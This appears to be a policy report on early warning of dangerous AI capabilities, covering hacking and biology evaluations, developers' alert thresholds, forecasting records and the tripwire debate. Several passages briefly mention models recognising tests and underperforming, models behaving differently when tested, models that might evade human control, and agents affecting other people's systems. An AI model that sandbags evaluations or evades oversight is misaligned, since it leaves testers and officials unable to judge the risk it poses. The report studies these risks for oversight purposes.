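Time horizon is easier to interpret than a benchmark score, because an official can picture a hacking task that takes an expert a week. To measure it, testers need tasks that skilled people have already been timed on. As models improve, testers need longer tasks, and paying people to complete them costs more.

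For biological weapons, the closest measure of danger is how much a model helps someone with little training. Testers can have experts grade the model's answers, or run a trial in which only some novices use the model. The result depends on the baseline chosen for comparison. According to METR, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. If testers compared each model only with the one before it, ten small improvements could add up to a dangerous one without any single test showing a large gain. The main drawback of trials is that they are slow, as Anthropic found with its laboratory trial.

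The share of AI research that AI systems do is the broadest of the five indicators. Sarma and colleagues consider how much AI speeds up AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains, and think developers are best placed to track it. But the share is hard to define. If agents write 90 per cent of a company's code while staff choose every experiment, the company could defend a figure of 90 per cent or one close to zero.

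### Early-warning evaluations

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains the most explicit published design for an alert threshold. The company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines a "critical capability level", the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm. Staff run "early warning evaluations" to find out how close a model is to that level. They give the model tools and extra computing time to measure what people could build with it, not just what it can do alone.

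For each critical level, the company sets a lower alert threshold. A model that reaches this threshold may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The gap between the two, which the company calls a safety buffer, must be wide enough to cover the progress models make between assessments.

In the first version of the framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every three months of fine-tuning and every sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. If a model's hacking skill rose in proportion to effective compute, it could go from a quarter of the dangerous level to one and a half times that level between two tests.

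The current version ties assessments to events instead. A new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first release outside the company, although some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, may not need one. Later versions get another only if they have gained enough ability to undermine the earlier judgement that the risk was acceptable. Staff check for such gains after each round of post-training, the refinement that follows a model's main training. They may also test more often, or move the alert threshold, if progress is too fast for the existing buffer.

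When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff and, if necessary, outside experts judge how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. If they decide that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the threshold. This makes sense if the first threshold was too low, but a company could also do it to avoid an inconvenient alert. Outsiders could tell which had happened only if the company published the old threshold, the new one and its reasons for the change.

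*Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for hacking. But Google need not tell a government about such an alert. It "aims" to share information with the authorities if it judges that a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Google therefore gets the early warning, but the utilities in the water example might hear nothing until the buffer was gone.

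In April 2026 Google DeepMind added lower "tracked capability levels", which are meant to reveal less extreme risks sooner (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, in a later update to the post). So far these levels cover weapons of mass destruction and models that might evade human control, but not hacking.

A model reaches some critical levels only after the event that analysts wanted to foresee has happened, so all the warning has to come from the alert threshold below. For example, a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's levels for AI research when people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates.

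Other developers time their tests differently. Those of Microsoft, Naver and G42 come from METR's comparison of December 2025.

- Microsoft checks its models during and after their main training run, before release and at least every six months. Only models with frontier-level abilities get a deeper test for dangerous capabilities.
- Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold.
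- G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, starts with benchmarks. If its model does worse than another company's model that is definitely below the danger threshold, G42 presumes that its own is below it too.
- Until February 2026, Anthropic combined its six-month rule with a full assessment after any fourfold increase in effective compute. It now publishes regular risk reports.
- OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

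G42's method requires very few resources, but it copies any mistake the other company's testers made. It would also miss a model that is mediocre in general but unusually good at one dangerous task.

Few of these companies state a safety margin as a number, and Anthropic gave up its fixed one in 2024. OpenAI calls for safeguards before release when a model reaches its "High" danger level, and during development as well when it reaches "Critical". OpenAI defines High as a lesser danger and does not set it at a measured distance from Critical, so a model that reaches High might be two months or two years from Critical. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which describes the industry's own practice, acknowledges that thresholds for hacking can be hard to set and evaluate.

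### How much time an alert leaves

Suppose officials would regard a model as dangerous if it could complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, and the best model now manages 10. The time they have left to act is:

*Time left = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level ÷ current level) − testing interval − analysis − routing*

The logarithm is the number of doublings left before the model becomes dangerous. Here 40 ÷ 10 is 4, and log₂(4) is 2, so two doublings remain.

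If the model's skill doubles every four months, slightly faster than the rate UK AISI estimated for hacking in February 2026, it becomes dangerous in eight months. Suppose testers have just finished a round and the next is three months away. Analysts then need a month to confirm the result, and the result takes another month to reach an official who can act. After these five months of delay, three months remain, about twice the six weeks needed for the water repair.

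With a doubling time of 89 days, the model takes only 178 days. The same delays then leave 26 days, which would be too few to finish the repair in time.

The formula assumes the worst case, in which the model passes the alert threshold just after a test. On average, the model would pass it halfway between two tests, so with tests three months apart, the wait until the next test would be six weeks rather than three months. The formula also assumes steady doubling, which suits time horizons better than success rates, because a success rate can't exceed 100 per cent and may climb steeply once a model has learned the hardest step.

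Small changes to the example make a large difference:

| Change to the example | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months left | 26 days left |
| Tests every month | 5 months left | Nearly 3 months left |
| Tests every six months | No time left | 2 months too late |
| Skill suddenly doubles after the last test | 1 month too late | 2 months too late |
| Skill suddenly quadruples after the last test | 5 months too late | 5 months too late |

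Officials can do little about the doubling time, but a cheaper test that runs every month gives them two more months in either column. The cost of an indicator is therefore very important, and a crude monthly test may be worth more than an excellent one that runs twice a year.

A sudden jump is much harder to deal with. If a model's skill doubles overnight, the official loses one full doubling time of warning, and if it quadruples, the model is dangerous before anyone tests it again. In that case, more frequent tests would reveal the danger sooner but could not warn of it in advance. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 went well beyond UK AISI's trend for hacking, which suggests that planners should allow for jumps.

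Two errors have the same effect as a sudden doubling. Officials may have set the dangerous level twice as high as it should be, for instance because a 20-hour task is already enough to break into a poorly defended utility. Or the tests may have shown only half of the model's real skill, because an attacker will use better tools than the testers did. METR notes that OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. In the slower case, either error would take away four months of warning, more than the three months the official had left.

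The same calculation in reverse gives the alert threshold. If skill doubles every four months and the alert only has to warn that a model may become dangerous before the next quarterly test, the threshold can be about 60 per cent of the dangerous level. A model just below that point would raise no alert and would be close to dangerous at the next test. To leave time for analysis, routing and a six-week repair as well, the threshold has to be about a third of the dangerous level, or 22 per cent if skill doubles every 89 days. Officials should halve these figures to allow for one sudden doubling. A buffer wide enough for a developer to add its own safeguards can therefore be much too narrow for a water company.

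Nobody knows in advance which growth rate will hold. For security policy, Sarma and colleagues recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared is much worse than preparing too soon. In this calculation, that means using the shorter doubling time.

### How often an alert is right

Lowering the threshold causes more false alarms. Suppose testers examine 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous. The test detects 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones. It raises 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones, so only about 30 per cent of its alerts are correct.

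This result looks poor for a test that seems fairly accurate. Harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. The share of alerts that are correct therefore depends heavily on how common dangerous models are. If 1 per cent of models were dangerous, about 7 per cent of alerts would be correct, and if 20 per cent were dangerous, 67 per cent would be.

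Lowering the threshold might raise the detection rate to 95 per cent and the false-alarm rate to 30 per cent. Only one in seven alerts would then be correct. Officials would need to know this before receiving any alerts, or they might conclude after a few false alarms that the test was useless.

A second, equally accurate indicator helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. It would confirm 32 of the 40 correct alerts and, on average, 9.5 of the 95 false ones. When both indicators raise an alert, the alert is correct about 77 per cent of the time. But an official who acts only when both do so misses 18 of the 50 dangerous models, compared with 10 when using one indicator. If she acts on an alert from either, she misses 2, but 21 per cent of her alerts are correct.

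Indicators should rise together when a model really is dangerous, but in AI their errors are often related too, so several can be wrong at once. Two hacking benchmarks may both overstate a model's skill because their questions appeared in the same training data, or both understate it because the same testers used the same weak tools. A model that recognises tests and underperforms could distort every evaluation at once.

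Suppose the second indicator still detects four in five dangerous models, but repeats half of the first one's false alarms instead of a tenth. Both would then flag 32 dangerous models and about 48 harmless ones, so only 40 per cent of double alerts would be correct. If the second indicator always gave the same result as the first, the figure would stay at 30 per cent.

Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals, such as time horizons, scores on secret benchmarks and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. These signals come from partly different sources, which matters more than how many there are. In the water example, an intelligence report that hackers are asking for access to the model would add more information than a third test by the same company.

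The percentages in this example are illustrative. To measure what share of dangerous models a test detects, analysts would need many models already known to be dangerous, and no such collection exists. Sarma and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI forecasting, which has few settled predictions to check new ones against. The record of how well indicators have performed so far covers too few cases to yield reliable rates.

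### When a probability justifies action

An alert that is right 30 per cent of the time can still justify action. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. If the official acts, she risks the cost of a false alarm, *C_false*, and the chance that she will pay it for nothing is 1 − *p*. If she does nothing, she risks the harm that her action would have prevented, *C_miss*, with probability *p*. She should act when the expected cost of doing nothing is greater:

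*p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false*

Rearranging this gives the rule:

*p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)*

Suppose an attack on the water utilities would cause $100 million of damage, and asking the maker of the control software to start work on a repair costs $1 million if the alert is false. The official should ask whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 ÷ 101, or about 1 per cent. Postponing the model's release might cost $200 million, and would be justified only above 200 ÷ 300, or about 67 per cent. A single alert puts the probability at 30 per cent, which justifies asking for the repair but not postponing the release. Two independent alerts put it at 77 per cent, which justifies either.

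The same alert can therefore be reliable enough to justify one response but far too weak to justify another, so officials assessing its reliability also have to consider which response it would trigger.

The costs are harder to estimate than this example suggests. The estimate for a false alarm has to include lost trust as well as money. The developer pays for a postponed release, while the utilities and their customers pay for an attack, so the two sides will probably propose different figures.

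Under the rule, action is also justified at a probability of one in 10,000 if a miss would be a catastrophe 10,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, but no analyst can tell one in 10,000 from one in a million. Sarma and colleagues object that an appeal to such disasters can justify almost any precaution. They list easily overlooked drawbacks, such as rules that favour large companies over start-ups, limits on defensive uses of AI, and research that nobody attempts. They prefer measures that are useful in many possible futures, such as repairing water systems, which also makes them safer against human hackers.

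### The dispute over tripwires

A tripwire is an indicator value that automatically triggers a response chosen in advance. Sarma and colleagues advise against using their indicators this way, and would instead use them to organise regular assessments and give officials a shared vocabulary. They argue that capability thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people will dispute what it means when a model crosses one, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks that researchers expected to last for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy.

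The historical part of this argument is weaker than the rest. Governments had not promised to act when a model passed a law examination, so their failure to react is weak evidence of what happens when someone has chosen a response beforehand. Supporters of tripwires could cite the same history as a reason to have them.

They can also use the "if-then" pairs of thresholds that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) calls for. If a measure of danger reaches a certain value, a measure of protection must reach another, and the developer pauses if it can't achieve that. In the water example, a developer might promise that if a model breaks into the test system in one attempt out of ten, the version for sale will refuse at least 99 of 100 such requests. Anyone who saw both results could check whether the developer had kept its promise.

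Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure them. Most frameworks left important decisions, including whether to pause, to the company's discretion, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Low scores were to be expected, because the reviewers took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have decades of accidents to learn from. The reviewers also graded only the documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests.

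Tripwires are attractive mainly because people choose the response before they have a reason to avoid it. A developer whose finished model crosses a threshold a week before release has strong reasons to decide that the threshold was wrong. The consequences of waiting can also be irreversible. Barnett argues that governments may be unable to tell when they are about to lose the ability to restrain AI, and therefore recommends a conservative approach. A model that took 10,000 chips or more to train can run on a few of them, and once its existence is known, it may be impossible to prove that every copy is gone.

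OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports both critics and supporters of tripwires. In August the company disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might meet its Critical threshold for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this evidence and the Hugging Face break-in made it more urgent to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. The threshold helped to prompt action before anyone had confirmed that the model met it. The same month, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework that contains the threshold, most of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the critical levels. Critics can argue that three-year-old thresholds no longer fitted the models, while supporters can argue that a company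 should not be free to change a threshold just as its model reaches it.

A tripwire works best when the response is modest. A coding benchmark, for example, is a poor measure of danger but good enough for deciding when to start testing for it. Magic, an American start-up that develops coding models, promised that if one of its models scored above 50 per cent on a public coding benchmark, it would put a full set of dangerous-capability tests in place before developing the model much further. If the tests weren't ready, the company would pause development until they were.

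The two camps are closer than the word "tripwire" suggests, because Sarma and colleagues also want explicit triggers for reassessment. They propose that planners revise any assumption of slow progress if AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Officials would have to reconsider their assumptions when a trigger is met, but would remain free to decide how to respond.

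Under the cost rule, an alert can automatically trigger responses that take little effort, even if it is usually wrong. These include telling a named official, repeating a test within two weeks and asking a second team to check the result. Postponing a release or shutting down a model is far more disruptive, and needs either much stronger evidence or someone's judgement. Notifying the official automatically would also save most of the month that the example allows for routing. With an 89-day doubling time, the official could then have nearly eight weeks instead of 26 days, enough for the water utilities to install their repair.

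## Whether dangerous gains have been foreseen

An alert threshold gives officials time to act only if a model's abilities grow gradually enough for testers to foresee a danger. If dangerous abilities appear unexpectedly, the best warning comes from whoever tests the finished model first.

Foreseeing a gain can mean several things. Few people who followed AI in 2025 doubted that models would get better at hacking, but it was much harder to predict when a model would first take over a whole simulated network, or which company would build it.

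### The debate over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei, then at Google, and his colleagues described "emergent abilities" of language models. They used the term for skills that small models lacked and larger ones had, and that researchers could not have predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. On some arithmetic tests, for example, scores stayed close to zero until models reached a certain size, and then rose steeply.

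Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford University replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, a model can get steadily better at each digit of a long sum while its score stays at zero. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, most of the sudden jumps became smooth improvement.

This makes gains easier to foresee, but a smooth improvement in skill can still produce a dangerous jump in how often attacks succeed. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes about 3 per cent of its attacks. At 96 per cent it completes 27 per cent, and at 98 per cent just over half.

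### The hacking tests

UK AISI has the best public record for checking whether testers foresaw a dangerous gain. Its "narrow cyber suite" consists of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness, for instance in a website or a compiled program. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that UK AISI staff timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. They then calculated the length of task that each model completes 80 per cent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

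UK AISI allows each model 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text that models read and write) per task. This limit makes old and new models comparable, but the results understate what the new ones can do. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that UK AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, UK AISI cut its estimate of how long it takes for the length of tasks models can handle to double, from 8 months to 4.7. An official planning for models that could handle tasks eight times as long would have expected them in two years on the November estimate, but in fourteen months on the February one. The February figure did not depend on any single model, since leaving out each one in turn gave results between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

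Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either estimate implied. The suite has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and did so on the sixth once testers lifted the token limit. UK AISI knows that both models beat the trend but not by how much, because it has no tasks long enough to make them fail.

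Its simulated networks, or "ranges", are closer to a real attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step range that would take a person about 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and never finished the range. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, a large but not astonishing improvement, but it completed the whole attack in three in ten attempts.

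Opus 4.6 was therefore a usable early sign. If a model can get halfway through a network takeover, a later model will probably complete one, but the partial success doesn't show whether that will happen in two months or a year.

UK AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its development. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in three of ten. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which makes it the closest of these tests to the water utilities example. The earlier version had got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computers.

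Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that succeeded 45 per cent of the time would often succeed three or six times in ten, so luck may explain part of the improvement on The Last Ones. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of improvement, because the earlier version had never finished that range.

The two versions also show that a warning can be outdated before anyone reads it. In Zvi Mowshowitz's May 2026 commentary *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, the head of Anthropic's early-access programme says its partners received the newer version at launch. UK AISI's April results therefore understated the capabilities of a model that dozens of organisations were already using.

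### Broader measures of progress

Results were less surprising on measures that cover more than hacking. METR calculates time horizons from more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a human expert needs. In March 2026 it tested an early version of Mythos Preview and estimated that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert at least 16 hours.

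Mowshowitz considers that result on trend. The horizon at an 80 per cent success rate was just under four hours, which he calls modestly above trend. UK AISI calculates from METR's data a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, and including Mythos Preview shortens it only to 4 months.

The 16-hour figure is weak evidence that nothing unusual happened. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. That range covers almost three doublings, or about eleven months of progress at the recent pace, so a large jump could easily have gone undetected. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Officials also cannot rely on METR alone for early warning because, according to the same page, an evaluation usually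 takes at least one to two weeks, and in May METR had published no time horizon for GPT-5.5.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, objects that success half the time is a low bar. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that stricter standards leave plenty of room for improvement on METR's tasks, and that a process that has doubled for a while need not keep doubling. There is good reason to doubt that a model that fails this often can replace a software engineer. Unreliability is less reassuring about hacking, because an attacker who succeeds in only three of ten attempts still gets in, unless the failures alert the defenders.

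The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that analysts can compare models even after the older tests have become too easy. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the trend implied about 159 when Mythos Preview appeared the following April. Epoch AI had not published a score for Mythos Preview at that point, but Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports an outside estimate of about 161, which he had heard was slightly too high. The two-point difference equals less than two months of progress and is smaller than the margin of error on a typical recent score, which is about three points either way.

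The index has not always risen so regularly. Epoch AI finds that its growth sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, and that progress in METR's data sped up by a smaller amount that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. Extending that pace from the best model of February 2024 gives a forecast top score of about 139 for March 2026. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 passed that level in December 2024, and by March 2026 the best model had reached 159. A trend can therefore give good forecasts for two years and then fail when developers find a better method.

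### How one model can be both on trend and a surprise

These results for Mythos Preview seem to conflict, but most of the differences have ordinary explanations.

| Measure | Mythos Preview against the trend | What the measure cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's hacking tasks | Far above | How far above, because the model completed the longest tasks |
| UK AISI's ranges | First model to finish both | Whether it could beat active defenders |
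| Epoch AI's index for hacking only | About 7 months ahead | Whether it is much better at finding flaws |
| METR, 80 per cent success | Modestly above | What the later, stronger version could do |
| METR, 50 per cent success | Roughly on trend | Whether a large jump took place |
| Epoch AI's general index | Roughly on trend, by outside estimates | A jump in one dangerous skill |

A general index averages over many skills, so a jump in one skill barely moves it. When Epoch AI applied a modified version of its method to about fifteen hacking benchmarks, Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. An official responsible for water systems should give more weight to the hacking index, but she would have to know in advance to watch hacking.

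In hacking, Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance at exploiting known flaws, but was unsure how much better it was at finding new ones. Reports of serious flaws at 21 large organisations rose to 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But the organisations were also spending far more on searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked piece of free software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

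Whether a jump is visible also depends on the benchmark. On CyberGym, which asks models to trigger known flaws in real software, Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 81.8 per cent. *How good is Mythos?*, an independent analysis, places the first score almost exactly on the trend line and treats it as the strongest evidence against a large jump. Epoch AI suspects that the best models have already reached the practical limit of this test, partly because some of its descriptions are too vague for any model to follow. If so, even a large jump would not have shown up in CyberGym scores.

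The same progress also looks different on each scale. If the general index gains 14 points a year while time horizons double every four months, each doubling corresponds to fewer than five index points. A sudden doubling of the time horizon would therefore raise the index by little more than its margin of error.

Finally, analysts compared Mythos Preview with different predecessors. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the model represented about six months of progress in two. On Epoch AI's scale, it scored 161, up from 155 for Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, which amounts to about five months of progress in two. But OpenAI already had a model at 159, so Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitor, as Todd suggests. Anthropic's six-month figure is also uncertain because most of the benchmarks behind it were too easy for the new model, according to *Epoch Capabilities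 Index (ECI)*, a set of unofficial notes on the model's system card.

Todd thinks the most likely causes of the apparent jump are chance and an unusually large increase in training compute. Because Mythos Preview's price is about five times its predecessor's, he infers that the model may also be about five times as large. If he is right, Anthropic knew months in advance that it was training a much larger model, and outsiders did not. This supports the proposal by Kolt and colleagues that developers should tell governments about upcoming training runs. With that information, officials could have expected a model above the trend and booked testers for the spring, though they would not have known that it would be good at hacking.

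Mowshowitz blames the American government's surprise largely on its testing centre's small budget. The British experience suggests that a larger budget would have helped only partly. UK AISI had more money, tracked the right skill and corrected its estimate in February, but the next models still exceeded the corrected estimate.

### How well forecasters have done

Human forecasters can use more than trend lines, so their record is a separate test. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on earlier questions, gave probabilities for future events. The institute checked the near-term results in 2025 and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress.

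| What AI had achieved by July 2025 | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

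On average, the specialists gave these outcomes a probability of about 25 per cent and the superforecasters about 10 per cent. The four questions are not independent, because anyone who expected slow progress in general would have got them all wrong, so the result is closer to one large error than to four. None of the questions concerned a dangerous ability. But the superforecasters, who are usually the best at forecasting, did worse than the specialists, which should worry an official who plans to rely on generalists for warnings about AI.

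Longer-range forecasts have been unstable. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047. A survey a year earlier had put it at 2060. They therefore want monitoring systems that can extrapolate trends and also detect sudden breaks in them.

Forecasters can also overestimate gains. Before METR published its result for Mythos Preview, Todd used Anthropic's index to predict an 80 per cent time horizon of around six hours. METR measured less than four hours, although it tested the early version. His prediction was still useful because he stated a number and said beforehand what it would mean.

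### Gains that tests can miss

Stanford HAI's annual review of AI (2026) finds that evaluations designed to remain difficult for years are now saturated within months. UK AISI is building harder ranges and adding active defences to them.

A model can become more capable without further training. UK AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its ranges, forty times the limit in its narrow suite, and expects that recent models would do even better with more. An attacker with a larger budget can therefore get more out of the same model than testers did. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, says in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) that gains increasingly come from combining models with tools and the systems around them. An official who waits for a new release may therefore miss a gain that comes from connecting an old model to better hacking software.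 Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

### Biology and the 153-person trial

Biology has no series of results comparable to UK AISI's on hacking, and most of the evidence concerns knowledge. One benchmark study found that frontier models in 2025 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, but *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) points out that it measured knowledge and not the ability to make a weapon. UK AISI checked in a real laboratory whether written plans were workable. Non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus when they used AI as when they used only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

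The largest test of practical work gave a less alarming result. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Over eight weeks, they attempted five harmless tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6 per cent), a difference too small to be meaningful.

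The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69 per cent succeeded, against 55 per cent of the group without AI. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore evidence against a fivefold effect on laboratory work like the one UK AISI found for written plans, but its results are consistent with both a small hindrance and a doubling of novices' success.

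The trial is also a single measurement of models available in mid-2025. Analysts need several comparable results to estimate a doubling time, and nobody has repeated this trial on each new generation of models. Forecasts don't make up for the missing data. In another study by the Forecasting Research Institute, most biosecurity experts expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030. Tests run with the institute's help indicated that a model had already done so by April 2025.

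Hersman, a former head of the US defence agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, warns of a biological "Mythos moment". She notes that the route from capability to misuse is clear in hacking, where attacks are common, but much less clear in biology, where they are rare. Biological testers therefore have fewer past cases and fewer measurements to learn from, so a dangerous gain is more likely to come as a surprise in biology than in hacking, even if progress is no faster.

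### Measuring AI's share of AI research

If AI systems begin to speed up AI research substantially, every forecast based on past trends could underestimate future progress. In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype measure of this, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. By this measure, Claude "led" under 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February and 26 per cent in August.

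Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI. At level 0, people work without AI. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, called "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, AI would find a problem, solve it and put the solution into use without human involvement. By August, more than 90 per cent of the work had reached at least level 3, and none had reached level 5.

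Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal records such as messages on Slack, the workplace chat service, so Claude was partly grading Claude. The company might also benefit from a high figure, although it has presented the figure as a reason for public concern. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it promises to let outside evaluators monitor such measures from inside the company. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that the company also says other developers could produce the same index, with third parties to validate it. Having independent raters score a sample of the same records would be a good start.

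Even an honest rating could exaggerate the speed of change, for the same reason the old arithmetic tests did. Suppose Claude could do most of a certain kind of task in February but needed correction at two points, and by August needed none. That small improvement would have moved the whole category from level 3 to level 4. The index also doesn't measure how important the tasks are. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but remained far behind them in choosing which goals to pursue.

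The evidence on actual research speed suggests more modest gains. Anthropic judged in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Its researchers had earlier estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Todd distrusts such surveys because a METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. He cites an outside estimate of 1.6 times, and calculates that this would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2 times because research also needs computing power, which AI assistance does not supply.

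METR (2026) reached a similar view of the survey evidence in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the company's survey of how staff used its models provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions too coarse. But its other main criticism, that Anthropic's argument had overlooked the possibility of research accelerating substantially well before AI could do all of it, was a reason for more caution. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, not that the danger was high.

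Epoch AI's general index provides a rough outside check. The best score was 156.2 in early February 2026 and 162.5 in early June. At the usual pace it would have reached 161, and at twice that pace almost 166. The actual score is closer to the first figure, but the margin of error just includes the second. The comparison is also too early to be conclusive, because a model released in June depends on research from months before, when Claude led very little of Anthropic's work. If automation is speeding up research, the index will show it only after the resulting models have been trained and tested. Anthropic's figure could provide an earlier warning, but so far it covers only one company and no one has independently checked it.

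## Whether private firms warn promptly and candidly

Some of the best signs of a coming gain, such as how much of its research a company has handed over to AI, exist only in the company's own records. Officials therefore need developers to report their findings early, including the worst ones. In 2026 developers announced two dangerous capabilities before anyone was known to have misused them, but they were slower to report what their AI agents had already done to other people's systems.

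### How watching a company differs from watching a state

Warning analysts developed their methods for watching foreign governments. An intelligence agency can intercept a foreign army's messages or recruit one of its officers, but American law restricts the use of such methods against American companies. Executive Order 12333, which has governed US intelligence work since 1981, treats most companies incorporated in the United States as "US persons". Agencies may collect information about US persons only for listed purposes, under procedures that the attorney general has approved. They also generally need a court order to intercept a US person's communications, so an official who suspects that a developer is hiding a test result can't simply ask the NSA to read the developer's email.

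Access to what firms know depends on contracts, laws and goodwill. A testing agreement lasts only as long as both sides want it. A law can require a reluctant company to report, but only on the events that legislators thought to describe. An engineer who trusts an official may phone the same day, but her employer can tell her to stop.

The government also has reasons to go easy on these companies. It buys from them, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The government also counts on them to keep the country ahead. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who chairs SIF, said in December 2026 that cooperation with them was "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security". An official who receives a bad report about a supplier may have to choose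 between acting on it and keeping a product that her own department uses.

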